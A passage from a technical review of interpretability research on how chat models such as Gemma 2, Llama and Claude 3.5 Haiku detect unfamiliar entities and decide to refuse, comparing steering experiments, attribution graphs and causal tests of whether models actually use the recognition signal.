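This is good evidence that the directions influence recall, but it doesn't fully explain refusal. Weaker attention to the film makes "Lumet" less likely, but a model that can't recall the director could still answer "Hitchcock". For the model to refuse, the opening words of a refusal have to score higher than every name. Either they already score fairly high and rank first once recall fails, or the unknown-entity direction also raises their score in some other way.

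Changes in attention do not consistently match changes in refusal. The known-entity latent reliably raised attention in Gemma 2 2B but reduced refusals only slightly, and in Llama it raised attention without reducing refusals. In Gemma 2 9B, the top unknown-entity latent increased refusals but barely lowered attention compared with random latents. If these directions changed refusal only through attention, the two effects should occur together. The comparison is rough because the attention tests used weaker steering (α = 100 in the Gemma models and 20 in Llama) and sentence completions instead of questions. A direct test would steer the tuned model while holding the heads' attention at its unsteered values. If the model still refused, the direction would have to cause refusal in some other way.

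### Asking the model whether it knows the entity

A refusal is only indirect evidence that a model treats an entity as unknown, so Ferrando and colleagues also asked the model directly, "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no", changing the entity type and name for each entity. They measured the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". A difference of 2 would make "Yes" about seven times as probable as "No".

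Gemma 2 2B was more likely to answer "Yes" than "No" even for entities it did not know. Steering with the unknown-entity latent narrowed this gap on questions about known entities. Steering with the known-entity latent widened it slightly on questions about unknown entities. The researchers compared both latents with random ones. They found a similar pattern in Gemma 2 9B.

The model does not need to recall a birth date or director to answer this question, so the effect suggests that the directions influence more than the extraction of attributes. However, the model might still judge its familiarity with a name by whether any facts come up. The bias towards "Yes" also shows that a model can have a usable internal signal and still report its knowledge inaccurately. Without steering, the same model abstains on about a third of questions about unknown entities, yet on average it says it knows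 them.

### What instruction tuning adds

The evidence that the signal exists before tuning doesn't depend on steering. The latents separate known from unknown entities in the base model, and Tamoyan and colleagues found a related signal for individual facts in the Pythia base models. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports that tuning Gemma 2 2B hardly changed the angle between a direction for detecting invented entities and one for refusing, although it shifted the model's activations.

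To show that tuning made the connection to refusal, one would need to steer the base model as well. Pretraining text contains sentences such as "little is known about his early life", and these presumably follow obscure names more often than famous ones. A base model might therefore already link unfamiliar names with admissions of ignorance. If R is the refusal rate on the same questions in the same format, the contribution of tuning is

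(R_tuned, steered − R_tuned) − (R_base, steered − R_base)

Ferrando and colleagues counted refusals only in the tuned models, so their results don't show how much of steering's effect is due to tuning. Suppose steering raises the tuned model's refusal rate from 30% to 95%. Tuning accounts for 60 of those 65 points if steering raises the base model's rate from 5% to 10%, but only 10 if it raises the base model's rate from 5% to 60%.

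Comparing tuned models provides some indirect evidence that instruction tuning does not automatically connect the familiarity signal to refusal. Brzezinka found the signal in all four families tested: Gemma 4, Qwen3 and two families adapted to Polish, Bielik and PLLuM. All the models were instruction-tuned, but when the largest from each family was tested for refusal, only Gemma 4 ever refused, while the other three gave 1,600 answers each without refusing. The content of the training data probably matters. Ferrando and colleagues point out that the developers of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 both describe training their models to refuse, which Google says improved Gemma's factuality scores.

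In Gemma 4, the connection also depends on the subject. The model refused 52–64% of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of questions about cities. Brzezinka interprets this as a policy of caution about biographies, in addition to the familiarity signal.

Studies of other abilities support the idea that fine-tuning reuses mechanisms already in the base model. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham et al., 2024) examined how models keep track of entities within a text, before and after further training on mathematics. Largely the same circuit tracked entities before and after. The fine-tuned models performed better mainly because they handled information about the correct entity's position better. Arditi and colleagues took the direction that controls refusals of harmful requests in chat models and measured it in the corresponding base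 models, which do not refuse such requests. For both harmful and harmless instructions, its activation in the base models was similar to that in the chat models. They concluded that safety training had repurposed the direction.

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They patched vectors between true and false statements to find where the models process facts. In Llama, the resulting maps for the base and tuned versions correlated at 0.98 or higher. Vectors from the base model nearly always worked in the tuned model, but vectors from the tuned model often failed in the base model. They infer that tuning keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones.

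They also computed a direction for harmful requests separately in base and tuned models. The two directions differed, and the one from the base model had little effect on refusals in the tuned model. This result and that of Arditi and colleagues can both be true, although they seem to conflict, because many directions can separate harmful from harmless requests in a base model. The direction that the tuned model later uses for refusal is one of them, but a direction computed in the base model may be a different one. The unknown-entity latent better supports the idea that tuned models reuse directions from the base model, since it comes from the base model and changes refusals after tuning.

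There is also direct evidence that tuning creates new features. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at layer 13, the layer of the known-entity latent. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one shared dictionary for two models. Each latent has a single activation but two directions, one for each model. The lengths of these directions, L_chat and L_base, show where the latent matters:

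Δ = ½ × [1 + (L_chat − L_base) ÷ max(L_chat, L_base)]

A latent whose direction has the same length in both models has Δ = 0.5, and one whose direction has zero length in the base model has Δ = 1. The usual training method overcounts new features because its penalty can shrink a direction in the base model to zero even when the concept is present there. With a training method that largely avoids this problem, Minder and colleagues still found latents specific to the chat model. Some respond to false information, and others to different triggers for refusal. These latents also helped explain differences between the two models' predictions.

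So a chat model may combine the base model's signal for unfamiliar names with new features for deciding when to refuse. Minder and colleagues add that there is still no conclusive evidence that fine-tuning in general mostly repurposes existing abilities. Whether it does may also depend on the type of training. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) reports that training models to reason at length reorganises their internal dynamics globally.

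Knowledge refusals may share part of their mechanism with refusals of harmful requests. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four similar prompts: one that the model can't answer, one that it should not answer, and a harmless, answerable version of each. For each kind of refusal, they computed the average difference between the vectors for the refused prompts and their answerable versions. At the layer where the two differences were most alike, their cosine similarity was 0.70–0.79 in six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Features specific to each kind of refusal became prominent mainly in the upper layers.

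The overlap is uneven. A classifier trained on the harmful requests correctly classified 80–86% of the knowledge prompts, but one trained on the knowledge prompts managed only 58–63% of the harmful ones, where guessing gives 50%. The overlap may also be smaller for ordinary questions. Son and colleagues designed the unanswerable prompts to resemble sensitive ones, such as requests for someone's phone number, and kept only sets on which all six models behaved as intended. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found typical cosines of only 0.4–0.6. Asking who directed an unknown film raises no privacy or safety concern, so it would more cleanly test whether an unfamiliar name activates the same refusal direction as a harmful request.

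## The default refusal found in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe a default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. By their account, when Haiku acts as the assistant, it declines questions unless features for familiar entities or topics switch the refusal off. This is almost the reverse of the arrangement in Gemma 2, which refuses when steered with a signal for unfamiliar names.

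The refusal seems to depend on the chat format. Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", which uses an invented name, Haiku continues with "Pickleball". When a user asks the assistant which sport Batkin plays, Haiku replies with an apology and a statement that it can't find a definitive record of such a sports figure. The weights are the same in both cases. The wording differs a little, but the main change is the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's.

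### Tracing how features affect each other

A sparse autoencoder shows which features are active in a layer, but not how they influence one another. To study this, Lindsey and colleagues used a method from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which was developed alongside the Haiku study. They trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of Haiku's MLPs from a small number of active features, out of 30 million in total. Substituting these features for the MLPs gives a replacement model, whose steps are easier to interpret.

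The replacement model is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add error terms that make up the difference from the original. They also keep the original model's attention patterns fixed. The features then act on each other by simple addition:

contribution of feature s to feature t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

Feature t activates if the contributions it receives add up to more than its threshold. An attribution graph maps these contributions for one prompt, keeping only those that matter most for the next token. Researchers group similar features by hand and name each group.

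These graphs normally show only active features, so they don't show a refusal that another feature has suppressed. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the team found the suppressed features by comparing two nearly identical prompts, one about Michael Jordan and one about Michael Batkin, and looking at features active in at least one of them.

### Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin

For the question about Batkin, the researchers traced the model's computation back from "I", the first token of the apology. Features related to sport promote the names of sports, but a group of features called "can't answer" promotes the apology more strongly. In other text, the "can't answer" features are active when an assistant questions a user's premise or says that it lacks information.

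The "can't answer" features receive input from features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and an assistant, which is the main evidence that refusal is the default. They also receive input from a group of features called "unknown name". The tokens of "Michael Batkin" and a general feature for first names activate this group. The "unknown name" features seem to become active for any name unless something suppresses them, and nothing in this pathway involves a failed search for Batkin. Their label comes from their role in the graph, since in ordinary text they simply respond to surnames.

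Jordan's name activates features specific to him. These promote "basketball" and activate groups called "known answer" and "known entity". Both the Jordan features and the "known" groups inhibit the "can't answer" features. As a result, the "can't answer" group has only 10% of its activation for Batkin, and the "unknown name" group has 4%.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the model refuses when the total input to its "can't answer" features exceeds 2, and the chat format alone supplies 5. For Batkin, the "unknown name" features add 3, so the total is 8 and the model refuses. For Jordan, they add nothing and the "known answer" features subtract 7, so the total is −2 and the model answers. If neither of these sets of features were active, the total would be 5 and the model would still refuse.

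### Making the model invent a sport or decline

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested their account by changing the feature groups in Haiku itself. The table shows the results from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Strengths are multiples of a group's normal activation, and negative values make the activation negative.

| Question about | Group changed | Strength | Most probable start of the reply |
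|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | | Apology 99.7% |
| Batkin | Can't answer | −10× | Chess 39%, tennis 11.5% |
| Batkin | Unknown name | −20× | Chess 88%, apology 1% |
| Batkin | Known answer | +5× | Chess 51%, tennis 14%, apology 9% |
| Jordan | None | | Basketball 99.9% |
| Jordan | Can't answer | +20× | Apology 54%, basketball 34% |
| Jordan | Known answer | −20× | A token leading to words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" 91% |
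| Jordan | Unknown name | +20× | Basketball 99% |

All three changes to the Batkin prompt made Haiku invent a sport. In the Jordan prompt, suppressing the "known answer" features removed "basketball" from the likely replies, but it produced odd expressions of uncertainty instead of the usual apology. If those features were all that held back a default refusal, the apology should have returned. The graph partly explains why it didn't, because the features specific to Jordan also inhibit the refusal directly.

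Activating the "unknown name" features had almost no effect on the answer about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues found that stronger steering broke the model before it caused a refusal. They also noted that the steering strengths that had an effect were high compared with the features' normal activations, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

Another problem with using these experiments to confirm the graph is that the editing method holds features at fixed values up to a chosen layer, so changes in features before that layer automatically match the graph's direct effects. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's replies.

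### Recognising an author without naming the right paper

The same circuit may explain an invented answer that Haiku gave without any editing. Asked to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field, deep learning, but one he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, Haiku said it could not confidently name a paper.

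For Batson, the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features were active and the "known answer" features were not. When the researchers raised the "known answer" features to five times normal, Haiku said that Batson had written several papers but still declined to give a title. At fifteen times their normal activation, it called him an American author and credited him with a work called "The Batson Principle".

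Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and they inhibited the refusal features. When the researchers strongly suppressed these "known answer" and "known entity" features, Haiku refused to answer. It apologised and said that it couldn't name a specific paper without more context, but it still described Karpathy as having written many influential papers on deep learning.

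Lindsey and colleagues call the original reply a misfire, in which recognising Karpathy's name suppresses the refusal even though Haiku can't recall one of his papers. Without the refusal, the model has to produce some title, and a famous paper from the right field is a plausible guess. This would also fit the additive account of recall, in which features for deep learning and features for papers can both promote a title unrelated to the author.

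If this is right, the refusal depends partly on how likely the model is to know an answer, judged by the entity's familiarity. Lindsey and colleagues say it is unclear whether the circuit reflects any deeper awareness of what the model knows. Guessing from familiarity works well when people mostly ask about the best-known facts, but it fails when they ask about a famous person's obscure attributes.

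The Karpathy example doesn't fit this explanation neatly, however. In one reply printed with the experiments, Haiku first gives the same wrong paper, then corrects this to "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions", a 2015 paper that Karpathy did co-write. Haiku had apparently learned a correct answer but didn't give it first. If so, suppressing the refusal was not entirely a mistake, and the failure was at least partly one of recall. According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, such misfires can occur when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person, but Haiku knew Karpathy's field.

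The measured activations also raise a problem, because the "known answer" group was less active for Karpathy, about whom Haiku answered, than for Batkin, whom it refused to discuss. The group reached 28% of its Jordan level for Batkin, while none of the three groups in the figure exceeded 16% for Karpathy on what appears to be the same scale. In the numerical example, 16% of the group's effect would subtract only about 1 from the 5 that the chat format supplies, so the model would still refuse. Features specific to Karpathy may account for much of the suppression, as Jordan's partly do, or a few features in the group may matter more than the rest, which the group average would not show.

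The Karpathy and Batson prompts change the person but keep the relation the same, so they can't show whether the "known answer" features respond to the person or to the availability of an answer. Pairs of questions about the same person, as suggested above for the Gemma signals, would distinguish between these possibilities.

Other features can also affect the refusal when the model knows the answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports preliminary results that asking Haiku to play a child makes it more likely to say "I don't know", even in response to a question it can answer, and that a feature for a problem's difficulty affects the "unknown answer" features.

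### Two accounts of refusal

The Gemma 2 experiments suggest that a signal for an unknown entity triggers refusal. In Haiku, a signal for a known entity appears to cancel a refusal that is already on. Both accounts fit a simple formula:

refusal score = D + uU − kK

U is the strength of the unknown-entity signal, and K is the strength of the known-entity signal. The weights u and k are positive or zero, D is the starting level, and the model refuses if the score is above zero. In a pure trigger account, D is negative and k is zero, so the model answers unless U is high enough. In a pure default account, D is positive and u is zero, so the model refuses unless K is high enough.

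| Change | If an unknown-entity signal triggers refusal | If a known-entity signal cancels a default refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Set both signals to zero | Answers | Refuses |
| Raise U for a known entity | Refuses | Still answers |
| Set U to zero for an unknown entity | Answers | Still refuses |
| Raise K for an unknown entity | Still refuses | Answers |
| Set K to zero for a known entity | Still answers | Refuses |

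Raising the "unknown name" features for Jordan didn't make Haiku refuse, and raising the "known answer" features for Batkin made it answer. Both results support the default account. Suppressing the "unknown name" features for Batkin also made Haiku answer, which at first seems to suggest that those features trigger the refusal.

But the researchers pushed those features to −20 times their normal level instead of setting them to zero. In the numerical example, the "unknown name" features contribute 3 for Batkin. Setting them to zero leaves a total of 5, and the model still refuses. At −20 times, they contribute −60, which would cancel almost any default. The experiment shows that these features can influence the refusal, but not that the refusal depends on them. Setting a group of features exactly to zero would distinguish the accounts much better.

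In Gemma 2 2B, by contrast, steering with the unknown-entity latent affected refusals far more than steering with the known-entity latent. But the two studies used different features, steering strengths and ways of changing the model, so the contrast may partly reflect the methods.

Both accounts can be true of the same model, and the graph for Haiku contains both. The "unknown name" features promote refusal, as a trigger would, but they are on by default for any name, and familiar entities suppress them. This makes sense because a model can't store a feature for each of the unlimited names it has never seen, but it can learn to recognise familiar names and treat all others as unknown.

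This also fits the reuse hypothesis, if instruction tuning raises D in conversations with a user as well as connecting the signal for unfamiliar names to refusal. The most informative test of D would be to remove the input from the chat-format features on the Batkin prompt. If the model then named a sport, that would be good evidence that the format supplies the default. Lindsey and colleagues ran a similar test on a harmful request, for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. When they suppressed the chat-format features, Haiku replied with a warning instead of its usual refusal.

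*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for a different task. It examines what happens when researchers add a concept to a model's internal state. Features linked to a negative answer are active when they add nothing, and adding a concept suppresses them. The researchers propose that this makes the model's replies more assertive. The finding suggests that a default "no" that evidence can switch off may be a general pattern, but it isn't evidence about unknown entities.

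### Whether other models refuse by default

Refusal is not the default in every chat model. Brzezinka contrasts Haiku with the Bielik models, which represent invented athletes as unfamiliar but still write biographies of them and almost never decline. In the formula, D is so low for these models that even a strong signal for an unfamiliar name doesn't lead to refusal.

Kazei argues that answering is also the default in Qwen3 1.7B. In Kazei's test, all 147 of the model's refusals were to questions about events after its training data ended. Kazei then searched the 32,768 features of a sparse autoencoder and found one that was active before every refusal and promoted "As", the word that usually opens this model's refusals. No comparable feature marked the wrong answers. Kazei therefore suggests that the model tries to answer unless something marks the question as one to decline, and that training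 after pretraining determines a model's default.

Kazei groups Llama 3.2 3B with Haiku because the Llama model refused 97.5% of the questions about later events that it failed to answer correctly. But a high refusal rate doesn't show that a model refuses by default, since a strong trigger, such as a recent year in the question, could produce the same rate in a model that otherwise answers. Kazei also places Gemma 2 in this group, although Che and Li found that the 2B model abstained on only about a third of questions about unknown entities.

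In ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found a sequence that also looks more like answering by default. They compared the logits of the most probable token that starts an answer and the most probable token that starts an admission of ignorance:

margin = highest logit for answering − highest logit for abstaining

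A positive margin means the model is about to answer. On unanswerable questions, attention heads and MLPs in the first 80% of the layers pushed the margin up on average, even when the model went on to abstain. Components that promote abstention mostly acted later and were often too weak to reverse this increase. The margin remained positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

The order of the layers alone doesn't show which response is the default, but another experiment by Nguyen and colleagues comes closer to testing this. They removed components that push the models towards answering, which should bring back refusals if refusal is the default. Instead, the models switched from abstaining to answering far more often (31.7%) than from answering to abstaining (3.4%). However, these components also helped the models distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, so removing them may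 have damaged both responses. The questions also differed from those about Batkin, because some had no definitive answer and others lacked the passage needed to answer them.

The evidence for Haiku comes from a handful of prompts. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present the published cases as examples of mechanisms that exist, not as a survey of how the model usually behaves. Even in those cases, the graphs cover only a small part of the computation and don't explain why attention heads attend where they do. The missing explanation of attention matters here because, in Gemma 2, the recognition directions also change attention to the entity.

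The replacement model can also respond differently from the original when researchers intervene. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in both models, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over subsequent layers. An explanation that traces many steps from a name to an apology is therefore less certain than an explanation of a single step.

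Other groups have since applied the method to small open models. A 2025 review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations reports that these replications reproduced many of the original findings. Its examples include finding the capital of the state that contains Dallas and choosing a later year for the end of a war. The replications are stronger evidence for the method than for the refusal circuit.

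An informal experiment, published as a forum post, used the Jordan and Batkin names with the base version of Gemma 2 2B. Copying 4,697 features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin into the Batkin prompt, at twice their normal strength, raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the most probable sport. At five times their normal strength, the probability fell to 1.6%. In Arabic, copying the features at normal strength raised the probability of the word for "ball" from 18.7% to 28%, but doubling their strength reduced it to 5.2%.

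These results suggest that features from a known entity can produce an invented answer at much lower strengths than in Haiku, and that the workable range may depend on the language. But the copied features include some that represent facts about Jordan, so they could promote "basketball" without involving recognition. Removing the copied features from the Jordan prompt also reduced the probability of "basketball" by about as much as removing the same number of random features. The experiment doesn't test the central claim about Haiku, because a base model has no default refusal to cancel.

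## Whether the model uses the recognition signal when it refuses

A recognition signal can change refusals when researchers push it hard and still play almost no part in the refusals a model gives on its own. In an example with invented numbers, a model refuses when its refusal score exceeds 10, and

score = other cues + 0.1 × u

where u is the activation of an unknown-entity latent. For an unknown player, the other cues supply 12 and u is 5, so the score is 12.5 and the model refuses. For a famous player, the other cues supply 4 and u is 0, so the model answers. Here u separates the two players perfectly. Steering works too, since pushing u to 118 for the famous player raises the score to 15.8. Yet the latent accounts for only 0.5 of the natural difference of 8.5, and the model would still refuse the unknown player if u were zero.

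An edit can also change the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a network that has three hidden units. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second can affect the output but stays constant on ordinary inputs, so only the third normally carries information from the input to the output. Copying values along the direction halfway between the first and second units changes the output as much as copying the third, because this edit uses the variation in the first unit to change the second.

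Che and Li designed tests to tell such cases apart and applied them to the two Gemma 2 2B latents that Ferrando and colleagues found. They distinguish four claims about a feature.

| Claim | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The feature's value differs between two kinds of input | Measure the separation on new inputs |
| Control | Editing the feature changes the behaviour | Steer, and compare the value reached with the natural range |
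| Sufficiency | The feature's natural values are enough to produce the behaviour | Copy a natural value into an input that does not show the behaviour |
| Use | The model's own behaviour depends on the feature | Replace the natural value, or restore it after an earlier edit |

### How far the published steering goes

The first two claims held up. Both latents still separated known from unknown entities, and steering with the unknown-entity latent still made the model abstain more often. On 400 questions about unknown entities, steering at α = 400 turned 197 answers into abstentions and 13 abstentions into answers, which raised the abstention rate by 46 percentage points.

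Che and Li found that each unit added along the latent's direction raises its activation by only about 0.28, because a sparse autoencoder reads a latent with one vector and writes it with another. Steering by 400 units therefore raises the activation by 113. The median activation on questions about unknown entities is 4.8 without steering, so steering brings it to about 118. The highest activation without steering among 400 such questions was 31.7.

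For the next test, they used 400 new questions and set the latent to a target value at the entity token only. The natural target was the 95th percentile of the latent's unedited activations, and the high target was the value the published steering reaches.

| Unknown-entity latent | Value | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 4.8 (median) | 37.0% |
| Natural target | 15.5 | 38.5% |
| High target | 117.8 | 49.0% |

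The natural target added 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2. The high target added 12.

The natural target moved the latent about a tenth as far as the high target. If the effect were proportional to that distance, the natural target would have an effect of about 1.1 points, close to the 1.5 that Che and Li observed. The latent may therefore act through the same mechanism at both strengths but vary too little on ordinary questions to make much difference. Che and Li suggest that very large edits may trigger computations that the latent's natural variation never does, but these figures don't require that explanation.

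The effect also depends on the position of the edit. The same activation raised abstentions by 46 points when the steering covered the entity token and the rest of the prompt, but by only 12 points when it covered the entity token alone. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different questions from the same pool, but it suggests that much of the published effect depends on steering the tokens after the name, where Che and Li did not test natural values.

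As a check on their method, they fitted a refusal direction from pairs of prompts that differed only in an instruction to answer or refuse. Setting the position along this direction to its average for refused prompts raised refusals by 29 points on 100 new prompts, so an edit within the natural range can have a large effect. But this test was less demanding than changing a refusal by an edit at the entity token, because they edited the last token of the prompt, just before the reply, and the prompts tested whether the model obeyed an instruction.

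### Copying a name's advantage

Che and Li also tested the known-entity latent with their 500 pairs of common names and rare aliases. If the model is more accurate with common names because of this latent, copying the latent's value from the prompt with the common name into the prompt with the alias should make the model more accurate on the alias prompt.

| Change to the prompt with the rare alias | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
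|---|---|---|
| Use the common name instead | +11.2 | 7.6 to 14.8 |
| Copy the whole vector from the common name | +10.6 | 7.2 to 14.0 |
| Copy only the known-entity latent's value | −0.2 | −2.0 to 1.6 |

This is their most convincing negative result. The entity stays the same, and copying the whole vector shows that nearly all of the advantage passes through the edited position, but the latent's value carries almost none of it. However, the test measures correct answers, and a latent could affect refusal without contributing to recall.

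### Installation, removal and rescue

To test refusal directly, Che and Li paired 148 questions about known entities with questions of the same kind about unknown ones. They swapped the latent's value between the two questions in each pair. Let Y(question, value) be the abstention rate on one kind of question with feature values from one kind. The natural contrast is the difference between the unedited rates:

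contrast = Y(unknown, unknown) − Y(known, known)

Installation copies values from unknown entities into questions about known ones, and removal does the reverse:

installation = [Y(known, unknown) − Y(known, known)] ÷ contrast

removal = [Y(unknown, unknown) − Y(unknown, known)] ÷ contrast

An installation value of 1 means the feature's natural values are enough to reproduce the whole difference, and a removal value of 1 means the difference disappears without them.

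Gemma abstained on 86 of the 148 questions about unknown entities (58.1%) and 45 of the 148 about known entities (30.4%), a contrast of 41 questions, or 27.7 percentage points. Installing the unknown-entity latent's values turned 13 answers into abstentions and 8 abstentions into answers, a net gain of 5 abstentions, or about 3.4 percentage points. Dividing 5 by 41 gives an installation value of 0.12.

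The third test, rescue, has three stages. The model first answers the questions about unknown entities without any edit. The researchers then edit an earlier layer, which changes both the feature and the abstention rate. Finally, they keep that edit but restore the feature to its natural value in a later layer.

rescue = [Y(restored) − Y(early edit)] ÷ [Y(unedited) − Y(early edit)]

If the early edit acts only through the feature, restoring the feature undoes the whole effect, so rescue equals 1. Che and Li measure use as the larger of removal and rescue.

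| Feature | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, unknown-entity latent | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Gemma 2 2B, known-entity latent | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |
| Gemma 2 2B, mean-difference direction | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mean-difference direction | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Pythia 70M, grammatical number features | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The last row is a second positive control. It uses 147 features that Marks and colleagues (2025) had linked to the choice between verbs such as "is" and "are". Together they account for nearly all of the model's preference between the verbs, which shows that the tests can return high values. However, a single latent at one token is a much smaller target than 147 features in six layers.

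This control also showed that the results depend on how a value is written into the model. Che and Li tried a second method that matched the requested activations far more exactly, but installation fell to 0.80 and rescue to 0.56. Later layers take the residual stream as input, not the activations that an autoencoder computes from it, so two edits that produce the same activations can have different effects.

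None of the four results for the published latents differs clearly from zero, but they don't rule out a moderate role. The 95% interval is −0.10 to 0.34 for installing the unknown-entity latent and 0.00 to 0.39 for removing the known-entity latent. With 148 pairs, different outcomes on a few questions would change the result noticeably. The edits were also small. Swapping natural values of the unknown-entity latent moved the residual stream by about 16 units on average along the latent's direction, compared with 400 in the published steering.

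### Why installation and removal can disagree

A weak result for one latent could mean that familiarity matters but the latent captures only part of it, so Che and Li also tested mean-difference directions, which run from the average vector for known entities to the average for unknown ones. In Gemma, removing this direction's natural values eliminated 25 of the 41 extra abstentions on unknown entities. The interval for this share, 0.46 to 0.77, is far from zero. At least in this model, refusals depend on something that distinguishes unknown entities at the entity token, and the published latents capture little of it.

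The same kind of direction gave the opposite pattern in Llama, where installing it nearly reproduced the refusals but removing it hardly reduced them. Both patterns could arise if unknown entities produce two cues, A and B, and known entities produce neither. If either cue is enough for a refusal, installing A makes the model refuse a question about a known entity, but removing A from a question about an unknown one changes nothing because B remains. If the model needs both cues to refuse, installing A alone does nothing, while removing A stops the refusal.

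Llama looks more like the case where one cue is enough, and Gemma like the case where both are necessary. Gemma's low rescue value is consistent with this, since restoring one of two necessary cues shouldn't bring the refusals back. Llama's rescue value is less consistent. The early edit lowered its abstentions from 299 to 249 of 400, and restoring the direction brought back only 13 of the 50 lost. If the direction were enough by itself, restoring it should have brought back most of them.

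Whether these values are large also depends on the comparison. The natural contrast comes from changing the whole question, but the edits affect one token in one layer. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, argue for comparing any partial edit with a copy of the whole vector at the same place. In one of their examples, two film reviews differ in two words, and copying the vectors at either word alone in a small Qwen model moves the answer about half as far as copying the whole layer.

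Che and Li made this comparison for aliases but did not report it for refusals. If copying Gemma's whole vector at the entity token transferred 0.40 of the contrast, for example, the unknown-entity latent's 0.12 would be 30% of what this position can transfer.

High values need the same comparison, because part of a vector can have a larger effect than the whole. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for small changes, the effects of a vector's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole vector. If one part raises a score by 6 and the rest lowers it by 2, the whole vector raises it by only 4. They found such cases mostly in directions that researchers had trained to have a large effect. Mean-difference directions are computed without using their effect on the output, so they are less prone to the problem.

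### Detection and refusal at nearly right angles

Galeone and colleagues asked whether the direction that detects a fake entity is the same as the direction that makes a model refuse. If so, the cosine between the two directions should be close to 1. They used Gemma 2 2B and 100 questions, half about real entities and half about fake ones, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?"

A linear probe separated the fake entities from the real ones perfectly from layer 5 onwards. But the task was easy, since the length of the entity token's vector before the first layer already sorted the entities with 83% accuracy. The invented names evidently differed from real ones in ways that were easy to detect. One attention head also separated common real entities from obscure ones with an AUROC of 0.993, which suggests that the signal doesn't only reflect how odd a name is.

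Both directions come from the output vectors of hand-picked tokens, which determine each token's score. The detection direction is the average vector for tokens that begin cautious answers minus the average for tokens that begin confident ones. The refusal direction is the average for refusal tokens minus the average for compliance tokens.

| Direction | Tokens it promotes | Tokens it lowers |
|---|---|---|
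| Detection | I, Unfortunately, There, It, This | The, In, Paris, Tokyo, 1 |
| Refusal | No, cannot, doesn't, I | The, Yes, is, It |

The cosine between the two directions was 0.12 in Gemma 2 2B, an angle of about 83°, and between 0.12 and 0.20 in all four instruction-tuned models. Galeone and colleagues see this small positive value as a consistent property of language models, because two random directions in Gemma's space typically have a cosine of only about 0.02.

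The choice of tokens offers a simpler explanation. Both directions promote "I" and lower "The", while "It" appears on opposite sides. Suppose the output vectors all had length one and stood at right angles to each other. A token has a weight of 1/5 in the detection direction and 1/4 in the refusal direction, so the three shared tokens contribute

(1 + 1 − 1) × 1/5 × 1/4 = 0.05

to the dot product. Dividing by the lengths of the two averaged directions, √0.4 and √0.5, gives a cosine of 0.11. The overlap between the lists is therefore enough to produce roughly the value in Gemma, and it is the same in every model tested.

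Galeone and colleagues also computed a detection direction from the difference between the average vectors for fake and real entities, which didn't require choosing any tokens. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was −0.06, and adding it made Gemma refuse less often. This is better evidence that a direction can detect fake entities well and still be a poor way to control refusal.

A model can still use one direction to produce the other when the cosine between them is small, because the layers in between can read a signal along one direction and write their result along another. In Gemma 4 12B, Brzezinka found a cosine of only −0.14 between the familiarity direction at layer 30 and a separate refusal direction at layer 44, yet steering with the familiarity direction could make the model refuse every question about the famous athletes. Galeone and colleagues also conclude that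 the cosine can't predict how well a direction will steer. In their test, Llama 3.2 1B had a cosine of 0.20 and refused every question about the fake entities, while Gemma 2 2B invented answers about most of them.

### What tuning changed

In Gemma 2 2B, the cosine was 0.1197 before instruction tuning and 0.1200 after. Both directions come entirely from output vectors, so the similar values show only that tuning barely changed those vectors. They can't show where in the model recognition happens or whether the base model already connects it to refusal.

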